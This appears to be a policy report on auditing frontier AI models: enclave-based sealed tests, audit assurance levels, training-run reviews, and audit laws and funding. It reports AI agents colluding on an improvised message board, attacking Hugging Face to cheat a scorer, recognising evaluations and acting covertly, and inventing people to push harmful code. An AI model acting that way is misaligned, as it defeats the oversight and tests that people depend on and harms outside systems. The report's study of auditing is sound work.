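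An enclave in the developer's own data centre works best against deliberate cheating when it is combined with a contract. The contract can forbid tampering, give the auditor a right to inspect the server and set a penalty that increases $L$. The enclave makes it hard for the developer to claim that a breach was accidental.

A hostile state can get into data centres, recruit staff and pressure chip makers, so it can break both assumptions at once. Gloria Z therefore judges current enclaves inadequate for verifying international treaties. The same caution applies to audits whose questions would help a foreign weapons programme or where the model's weights are a target for foreign intelligence. Those audits would need a guarded site controlled by a government both parties trust, with the enclave as an extra layer of protection.

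## What can a sealed test not find out?

If nobody attacks the enclave and the agreed test runs on the agreed model, the auditor gets a trustworthy score on that test. Isaac and colleagues compare this to an exam whose questions the student hasn't seen in advance. Like an exam, a sealed test can have badly chosen questions, and it doesn't show how the model will behave in use. It also gives no information about the developer's security, its staff or how it trained the model.

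### Does the test measure the right thing?

A test is valid if its score reflects the property it is meant to measure. A low failure count on AILuminate, for example, shows that a model usually handles hazardous prompts well. It doesn't show how much an attacker would gain from the few bad answers, or from a long series of harmless-looking questions.

Secrecy can make a faulty test harder to notice. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a benchmark of hacking exercises called ExploitGym unintentionally included tasks that were impossible to solve as set up. Failing such a task doesn't measure a model's skill. Someone who reads the model's attempts might spot the problem, but in a sealed test the developer can't read the questions, and the auditor can't read the answers if the enclave releases only totals. AVERI was better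 placed to spot such faults in the Gemini test because Google let it read every answer.

A valid laboratory score may still be a poor guide to everyday use. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a NIST pilot that tested seven applications from five organisations at three levels. Model testing checked whether an application could do what its maker claimed, red teaming tried to make it fail, and field testing looked for benefits and harms while people used it under near-realistic conditions. A sealed benchmark run is closest to model testing.

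### Fixed questions and adaptive probing

A benchmark gives every model the same questions, which makes scores comparable but limits the auditor to problems that someone thought of beforehand. Brundage and colleagues prefer the approach of penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their computer systems. These testers look for unexpected failures and combine small weaknesses into a serious one. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise treats open-ended and adversarial testing as a way to see whether a developer's safety conclusions hold up when tested with different methods.

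An enclave doesn't rule out adaptive testing, where the auditor chooses each prompt based on the previous answer. AVERI could in principle have done this, because it sent encrypted prompts and decrypted the answers. Adaptive testing is harder under the full PySyft procedure, where both sides approve code before it runs and a new line of attack may need a new approval. The auditor could instead load an AI model that generates follow-up questions, and both sides would approve that model once. The developer would then have to limit what leaves the enclave, because it couldn't predict the attacking model's questions.

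### Tasks that need the outside world

Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, are harder to test. Many of these tasks require searching the web, downloading software or using online services, but an enclave normally blocks outgoing connections. If an agent searched the web during a secret test about a pathogen, its search terms could reveal the question. If the developer also owned the search engine, the developer would receive those terms directly.

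The auditor could put copies of websites and software inside the enclave. That should work for many programming tasks, but the copies can't include everything a resourceful agent might try to use. Allowing a few approved connections is risky. In the ExploitGym runs, OpenAI gave its agents access to an internal store of software packages so they could install programs. The agents used the store as a message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. A similar connection between an enclave and the outside could leak the questions or the weights.

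### When the model recognises the test

An enclave hides the questions from the developer, but the model has to read them and may recognise them as a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each closed-source developer did best.

It is less clear how much this ability changes behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its written reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% when it didn't. The model may have become suspicious mainly in blatant cases that it would have refused anyway. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing such suspicions changed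 how often models acted covertly, and another that found little or no effect on answers. At least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

### What lies outside the model

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the whole company. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor reaches a correct conclusion about one part and wrongly applies it to the whole. They describe four ways this can happen:

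- The auditor examines the best-known product and misses a riskier one, such as an internal model with wider permissions.
- The company changes the filters, tools or instructions around the model after the test.
- Parts that are safe separately become unsafe together, for instance when software links a cautious chat model to tools and lets it work for hours.
- The public service is secure, but the servers that store the weights are not.

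A sealed test of one model could give a correct result in all four cases while the company remained dangerous. For example, managers might routinely waive a safety rule. An auditor might learn this by interviewing employees, but no set of prompts would reveal it.

The framework has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Some of the access at the higher levels is for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

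| Level | Length | What the auditors do | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Test several versions of one system through an API, with safety filters on and off; read selected documents; interview key staff | Skills that are hard to bring out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | \$300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Use grey-box access; repeat some of the company's own tests; check safety cases, decision records and the deployed model | Problems in areas they didn't sample, long-running concealment | \$1 million or more |
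| AAL-3, high | Several years | Use white-box access to all models; monitor training and deployment continuously; examine anything they choose | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Add hardware checks, tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

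Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered the two highest levels not yet feasible. The levels are a proposal based on expert judgement and practice in other industries. Nobody has yet measured whether an AAL-2 audit, for example, catches the failures it is meant to catch.

A sealed benchmark run supplies one component of AAL-1, private testing, but falls short of that level by itself. MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see* credits the Gemini pilot with turning the framework into a working design. That is generous, because the published accounts mention no interviews, review of internal records or comparison of model versions.

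An enclave can, however, provide better evidence than AAL-1 requires on one narrow point, because the auditor doesn't have to take the company's word for which software ran. The framework lists hardware attestation among the methods for AAL-4. Enclaves could therefore be useful at every level, as long as nobody treats a test inside one as the whole audit.

### Looking at the training run

Even an auditor with full access to the finished model may test it too late to detect scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend and hides its intentions or abilities. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model will miss scheming only if the model is good at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning is too obscure for people to predict what it would do in other situations. Such a model might have revealed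 more earlier in training, before it learned to hide the behaviour.

Apollo therefore wants outsiders to examine the later stages of training, with three tiers of access:

- In checkpoint evaluations, the auditor tests versions of the model saved during training. The developer can run a fixed set of tests itself, or let the auditor question the saved versions through an API. Apollo prefers the API because the auditor can follow up on surprising answers.
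- In data inspections, the auditor examines what the model learned from, such as worked examples, practice tasks, the rules for rewarding answers, and records of the model's attempts.
- In process reviews, the developer documents each problem it noticed during training and what it did in response.

The process review addresses a problem that the other two could miss. If a developer sees alarming reasoning and trains the model to produce reasoning that looks more pleasant, the warning signs may disappear while their cause remains. Each correction may be sensible on its own, but after many rounds the developer has in effect trained the model to look good.

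Privacy methods protect some secrets better than others. Training data is valuable mainly in bulk, so a developer can keep it on its own machines and limit how much leaves. Apollo suggests that the auditor could send grading instructions for an AI model to apply to the data, and receive only the scores. An enclave could also hide the instructions from the developer. But Apollo expects the auditor to need some raw examples to improve the instructions. Other secrets, such as a training method, can be described in a sentence, so the developer has to rely on a non-disclosure agreement.

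Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and it hopes to do these assessments itself. According to MINT Research, Apollo tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 and found that, in one scenario, a late version sided with its grader against the developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. This supports part of the argument, because it shows that a developer or auditor can watch a worrying tendency grow during training. But the tendency was stronger in the later version, so the result isn't evidence that warning signs appear and then vanish.

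Developers already monitor their own training to some extent. MINT Research reports that Anthropic checked the training environments for its Mythos Preview model but had not measured how well the checks worked. Anthropic acknowledged that the checks did not catch some problematic environments until after it had trained on them.

### Six days at OpenAI

The most detailed outside investigation of 2026 used none of the technology for sealed tests. In July, while OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, roughly 1,200 agents began exchanging messages on a board they had improvised. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. METR concluded that their main aim was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could cheat it.

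Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The two sides had agreed on seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the benchmark had contributed. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether OpenAI's planned remedies were adequate.

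Within those limits, the researchers received more than 70,000 messages and files and the full written reasoning from about 1,300 agent runs, and they spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could also ask for more. At first they had about 285 runs, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196 runs, some of which they already had. They then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the runs that had written them. From this and other checks, they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board. A fixed test could not have replaced this investigation, because nobody knew in advance what to look for.

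The investigation still depended heavily on OpenAI. The researchers could not search its systems directly or question the main model, which OpenAI said it had shut down. They had too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the incident. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have caught one.

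OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had over a hundred. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. The researchers stand by their findings, but they admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced their wording and redactions. Admitting this makes the report more credible, but it also shows how a company can influence an auditor without giving instructions.

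A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

The excluded topics support part of that complaint. OpenAI published its own account on the day METR's report came out. According to MINT Research's summary, OpenAI had found increasing rates of complex cheating during a training run that contributed to the main model, and wrote that later training had reinforced the behaviour. This may be the most important fact about the incident, and the outside investigators had no mandate to check it. Michael Chen, who advises a California state agency on AI, called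 for outsiders to examine these findings in depth and pointed to Apollo's proposal. METR wants the same kind of inquiry in future and, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, asked companies to log such incidents and investigate how training and deployment had produced the motives behind the worst ones.

### A few insiders or many outsiders

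Goyal and colleagues describe possible arrangements ranging from a small group of embedded auditors with extensive access to many independent auditors with limited access. An embedded auditor works inside the company and can read records, question staff and change direction when something looks odd, as METR did. But few people have both the skills and the company's trust, and an auditor who offends the company may not be invited back.

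Remote auditors see less, but there can be many of them. Suppose twenty groups each run a secret test in an enclave. A developer can't easily befriend or pressure all of them, and if one makes a mistake, the others may contradict it. They can also bring expertise that no single team has, such as knowledge of a particular language or pathogen. But if they all test the same public model, they will all miss problems that exist only in internal models. The developer also decides who may connect to the enclave, unless a law or contract gives that decision to someone else.

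Some work fits neither arrangement well. OpenAI argues that few outsiders have the computing power and expertise to run large worst-case experiments, so it has asked outside reviewers to assess its methods and evidence instead. Their review can expose weak reasoning, but without attestation they have to trust that the developer ran the experiments honestly.

The two kinds of auditor could also divide the work, with embedded auditors choosing the questions and remote auditors repeating the tests after each update.

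### Reassurance or scrutiny?

The most serious criticism of sealed tests is that they let a company look well audited while it avoids more revealing questions. A developer gives up little by letting someone send secret prompts to a small public model, and it can then mention encryption, signed reports and respected partners, which may impress people who don't know how narrow the test was. Financial auditing has a similar problem. Brundage and colleagues point to an "expectations gap" between the public, who believe an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, and auditors, who promise much less.

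Defenders of sealed tests can reply that developers will admit only a few outsiders to their offices and records. If an enclave can handle the routine testing, those few people can spend their time on work that requires more trust, such as reviewing training data and security and interviewing staff. Similar methods can also examine more than a model's outputs, as EleutherAI and OpenMined showed when an auditor searched training documents without receiving them.

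The reply is reasonable, but it is a prediction about how developers will behave. Neither Google nor AVERI appears to have announced a deeper audit to follow the Gemini test. The critics' charge is also unproven, since Google has not used the test to claim that Gemini is safe or to refuse other kinds of access. The developers' next steps will be better evidence than the pilot. They will support the defenders if developers open their training records as well as offer sealed tests, and the critics if developers cite a sealed test as a reason to keep auditors away from those records.

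### What the public learns

OpenMined argues that doubts about whether test questions have leaked undermine confidence in AI evaluation everywhere. A sealed test can remove those doubts for the people who take part, but the public also needs to see a result. The public learned from the Gemini test only that the procedure worked, because AVERI gave its findings to Google in confidence.

The Hugging Face investigation had weaker technical protection, and a company had the right to redact, yet the public learned far more from it. Readers could see the agreed questions, the excluded topics, the evidence and the researchers' doubts. Cotra also published a personal account, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which calls the incident a major warning shot. All this depended on OpenAI's consent because, according to Goyal and colleagues, California's reporting law did not apply to the incident.

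There are good reasons to keep some results confidential. A detailed list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers, and a developer may need time to fix a problem. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators. The public would get a summary or redacted version that still covers the scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations.

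An auditor could keep the prompts secret and still publish the model version, the number of prompts in each hazard category, the failure rates with their margins of error, and the grading method. The auditor and the developer should agree before the test on what will be published. If the developer can wait to see the score before deciding whether to publish, it may release only good results. Suppose ten developers take a test, six pass and announce it, and four fail and keep quiet. The public couldn't tell the four that failed from developers that had never taken the test.

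## Who requires such audits, who pays, and why are they still rare?

No law yet requires an audit that hides the model from the auditor and the test from the developer. Illinois will require yearly outside audits of the largest developers from 2028, but these audits need not involve testing a model. The European Union can demand access to a model for its own evaluations. Most other outside testing depends on voluntary agreements, and in September 2026 the UK institute learned that these agreements guarantee little.

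### What Illinois will require

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires audits of developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations and had revenue above \$500 million in the previous year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that no other state requires independent audits of frontier developers.

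From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's central section. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a safety framework, which explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and protects unreleased weights. An auditor might therefore confirm, without running any tests itself, that a developer had tested its model in the way its framework describes.

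The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted copies of anything the developer published with redactions. The Act doesn't mention access to internals or to versions without safeguards, so the developer and auditor could disagree about whether the model itself counts as "materials". The Act is much more specific about how the developer may protect its secrets: it may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to review everything on its premises.

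Nothing in the Act keeps the auditor's test secret from the developer. The audit report must describe the auditor's methods, and the developer receives it and publishes a redacted copy. The developer may redact the copy to protect its own trade secrets and cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. These grounds might cover questions about weapons, but not ordinary questions that an auditor wants to reuse. An auditor could describe its methods without listing its questions, but the developer could still log whatever the auditor typed into its systems.

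The Act requires a developer's framework to explain how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and the state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework. A developer that promised double-blind tests in its framework could therefore be fined for skipping them. The fines are small, at most \$1 million for a first violation and \$3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues expect an audit at their second level of assurance to cost \$1 million or more, so the fine for skipping a first audit might be no more than the price of the audit.

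### California, Europe and Congress

California's SB 53 and New York's law require developers to publish safety information and report incidents. The law firm Cooley (2026) contrasts this reliance on companies' own documents with the independent checking that Illinois has added. Because the two earlier laws don't require audits, there is no need for them to specify how much access an auditor gets. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the three state laws' shared framework as the basis for a de facto national standard.

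The EU's AI Act gives regulators stronger powers of access. Article 92 lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts. The office can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential, but the Act has no rule for keeping the AI Office's test questions from the developer.

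Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act. AVERI, the nonprofit that tested Gemini, points out that signatories must already give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, as MINT Research reports. Exceptions include cases where a developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. The Code is more detailed about testing after release, when signatories should offer outside evaluators the model, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories also agree not to train on the inputs or outputs of these tests without the evaluators' permission.

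That last promise protects auditors from the most damaging kind of contamination but, like a zero-retention agreement, is hard for an outsider to check.

| Rule | Outside audit or test | Depth of access | Developer's secrets | Auditor's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 | Materials "reasonably necessary" | Detailed protection | No protection from the developer |
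| California SB 53 | Not required | Not set | Redaction of published documents | Not covered |
| EU Code of Practice | Required of signatories, with exceptions | "Adequate"; more specific after release | Developer can set security conditions | No training on it without permission |
| EU AI Act | AI Office may evaluate a model | API, other technical means, source code | Officials must keep them confidential | No specific protection |

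Congress has not settled who should be allowed to audit. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers (DLA Piper, 2026). In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. That bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

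Licensing auditors matters more when the test is secret, because outsiders can't read the questions and have to judge the auditor instead. Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws, though the company said it would rewrite that part. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own only if that law requires substantially equivalent audits.

### Access by agreement

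Without a legal right to test models, governments have mostly negotiated for access. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as the first of their kind. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI have since agreed to similar reviews.

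The UK institute also relies on voluntary agreements, and these have sometimes given it deep access. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), Anthropic said in 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and data from its safety filters. Their findings led Anthropic to change its defences. According to CEPA, a think tank, the institute also found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and all of them were fixed before OpenAI released the model to the public.

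The public learns little about these arrangements. In January 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. The minister replied that the government doesn't give a "running commentary" on testing (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether a developer refused a test or the institute never asked for one.

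### Why did the UK institute not get Mythos 5.1?

In one refusal that became public, Anthropic did not give Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK institute before its release, although comparable American organisations had received it, the Financial Times reported. The model, released to selected US organisations on 1 September 2026, lets vetted users do sensitive cybersecurity and biology research that the generally available version blocks. Anthropic gave no public explanation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

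Anthropic probably wasn't worried about its weights or trade secrets. It had already shown the institute non-public configurations and internal security information. It had also let the institute test Mythos 5, the previous model, when US restrictions limited that model to selected American organisations.

Pressure from the US government is a better explanation. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. An official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had said in its announcement of Mythos 5.1 that it was coordinating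 with the US government on wider access.

This evidence is circumstantial, because neither Anthropic nor the White House has said that the request was the reason for withholding Mythos 5.1. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month, so the policy, if it already applied, didn't always exclude the institute.

A dispute over testing might also have played a part. In August the institute had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents across 122 test runs, and Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of those actions. In one case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a real open-source project by inventing people who urged the maintainer to accept it. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. Ticong reports that Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations, but nobody has shown that this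 led it to withhold the next model.

Better privacy technology would probably not have changed the outcome. An enclave could have let British testers measure the model's hacking ability without receiving working attacks on American systems, which would have met part of the White House's stated concern. But it wouldn't have satisfied a government that wanted to go first because the companies were American.

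The White House reversed its request in October. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, apparently counting from Politico's report. By then Mythos 5.1 had been out for more than three weeks. The British AI minister said he was very confident that testing would continue, but that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

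Critics concluded that Britain should make testing mandatory, which would require legislation. Such a law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it couldn't force the US government to let the model leave the US. In June the US Commerce Secretary had ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts. Under a similar order, a company might have to choose between breaking American law and withdrawing its model from Britain.

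### What it takes to arrange one

When developers agree to an audit, both sides usually have to arrange it from scratch. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers grant non-public access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. A double-blind test also requires code review, and in both of OpenMined's enclave pilots the legal work and code review were a bigger burden than the computing.

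Six developers negotiating separately with twenty auditors would need 120 agreements. If all 26 organisations accepted the same standard terms, each would have to review and sign them only once. The parties would still have to agree on the scope of each audit, but not on who owns the answers or what happens after a leak.

The engineering work is harder to share. A developer has to make its inference code run in an enclave and decide which parts an auditor may read. Google judged it too much work to replace all of its proprietary functions with open-source ones, even for a small model. A larger model spread over several machines would take more work, and the developer might have to repeat some of it after changing the architecture.

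Shared software would reduce the work of reviewing code. The UK institute publishes Inspect, a free framework for writing and running model tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. If auditors wrote their tests in a common framework, a developer could review the framework once and then only the parts that differed between audits. Inspect doesn't by itself hide a test from the developer, so it would have to run inside an enclave.

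Another obstacle is the lack of established professional standards. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Brundage and colleagues describe the standards for outside assessment of AI companies as nascent, so the first auditors hired under the Act may end up setting them. Carly Tryens of AVERI similarly complains that the Illinois and EU rules call for security and privacy in audits but give little detail on how to achieve them. AVERI supported the Illinois bill and has helped build one possible solution, so it has an interest in stricter rules.

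A developer that agrees to an audit has to pay for lawyers and engineers, and risks a bad result that a competitor who refuses an audit will never face, all for uncertain benefits. The Decoder suggests that business customers and insurers could supply the missing pressure by demanding audits. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require audits in their own purchasing contracts. This could work sooner than a general law, because a government can set its own conditions when it buys AI services.

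### Who pays the auditor, and who chooses it?

An auditor that depends on a developer's money has a reason to be lenient. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that many assessors are small, so one company's contracts can make up much of their income. Some of their staff came from AI companies and may still hold shares they can't yet sell.

Illinois prohibits the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it prohibits fees that depend on the audit's result. The auditor must also list any conflicts of interest among its staff. However, the developer still chooses the auditor and can replace it the next year. If an auditor expects to keep a contract worth \$1 million a year for ten years, its first report puts \$9 million of future income at risk, even though the fee for that report is fixed.

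AVERI accepts no cash from frontier AI companies or their executives, but it does accept free use of models from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. These credits are less of a conflict than cash because AVERI can't pay salaries with them, but they still save it money, and a company could withdraw them. By contrast, FAR.AI, another nonprofit, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges developers for its services so that it doesn't subsidise private companies, and that it has strict safeguards for its independence.

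Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, doesn't expect donations to pay for audits on a large scale. He has suggested a pooled industry fund, or a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". According to MINT Research, he is most confident that auditors should have an explicit policy, because otherwise they could drift towards company money and weak standards. He cites financial auditing as a warning.

After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect and discipline audit firms. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke accreditation. They also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Listed companies still paid their own auditors after the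 American reform, which suggests that supervision can make such payments tolerable, but not that it removes the conflict of interest.

| Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer | Illinois SB 315 | The auditor wants to keep the client |
| Developer | An independent body | Brundage's "pay but not select" | The developer may not trust the auditor with its secrets |
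| All developers, through a pooled fund | The fund's managers | Also suggested by Brundage | The companies could influence the fund together |
| Donors | Auditor and developer, by agreement | AVERI's test of Gemini | Limited money, and the developer can refuse |
| Government | Government | UK AI Security Institute | Politics, and no power to compel access |

Privacy technology could help most with the second arrangement. A developer has good reason to refuse an auditor it didn't choose if that auditor will see its weights or internal documents. If the auditor only sends questions to an enclave and receives agreed results, the developer has much less reason to refuse. An outside body could then assign auditors in rotation, as long as each met the technical requirements.

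### The developers' case for caution

Developers have legitimate reasons to be careful about outside access. Goyal and colleagues note that even an ordinary API can help outsiders work out features of a model, extract training data, train a copy on its answers or find ways around its safeguards. A double-blind test makes some of these attacks harder to notice because the developer can't read the prompts. The developer therefore needs strict limits on what leaves the enclave and some assurance about who the auditor is.

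Outside tests can also cause harm. The UK institute's agents acted on real systems, although investigators found no real-world damage. Anthropic's review in September covered four incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during tests that should have been closed. A developer might reasonably insist on a well-sealed test and want to approve the containment before handing over a version with fewer safeguards. An enclave without outside connections would address much of this concern, except in tests that need the internet.

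Developers also worry about having to satisfy many governments at once. A CEPA article by a Google-sponsored policy fellow warns of overlapping test regimes with different standards. The concern is reasonable, since more than a dozen countries now have AI safety institutes or similar bodies, and preparing a separate enclave for each would be wasteful. Governments could instead accept one technical arrangement and bring their own secret questions to it, as Singapore's institute did when it tested Gemini after AVERI had.
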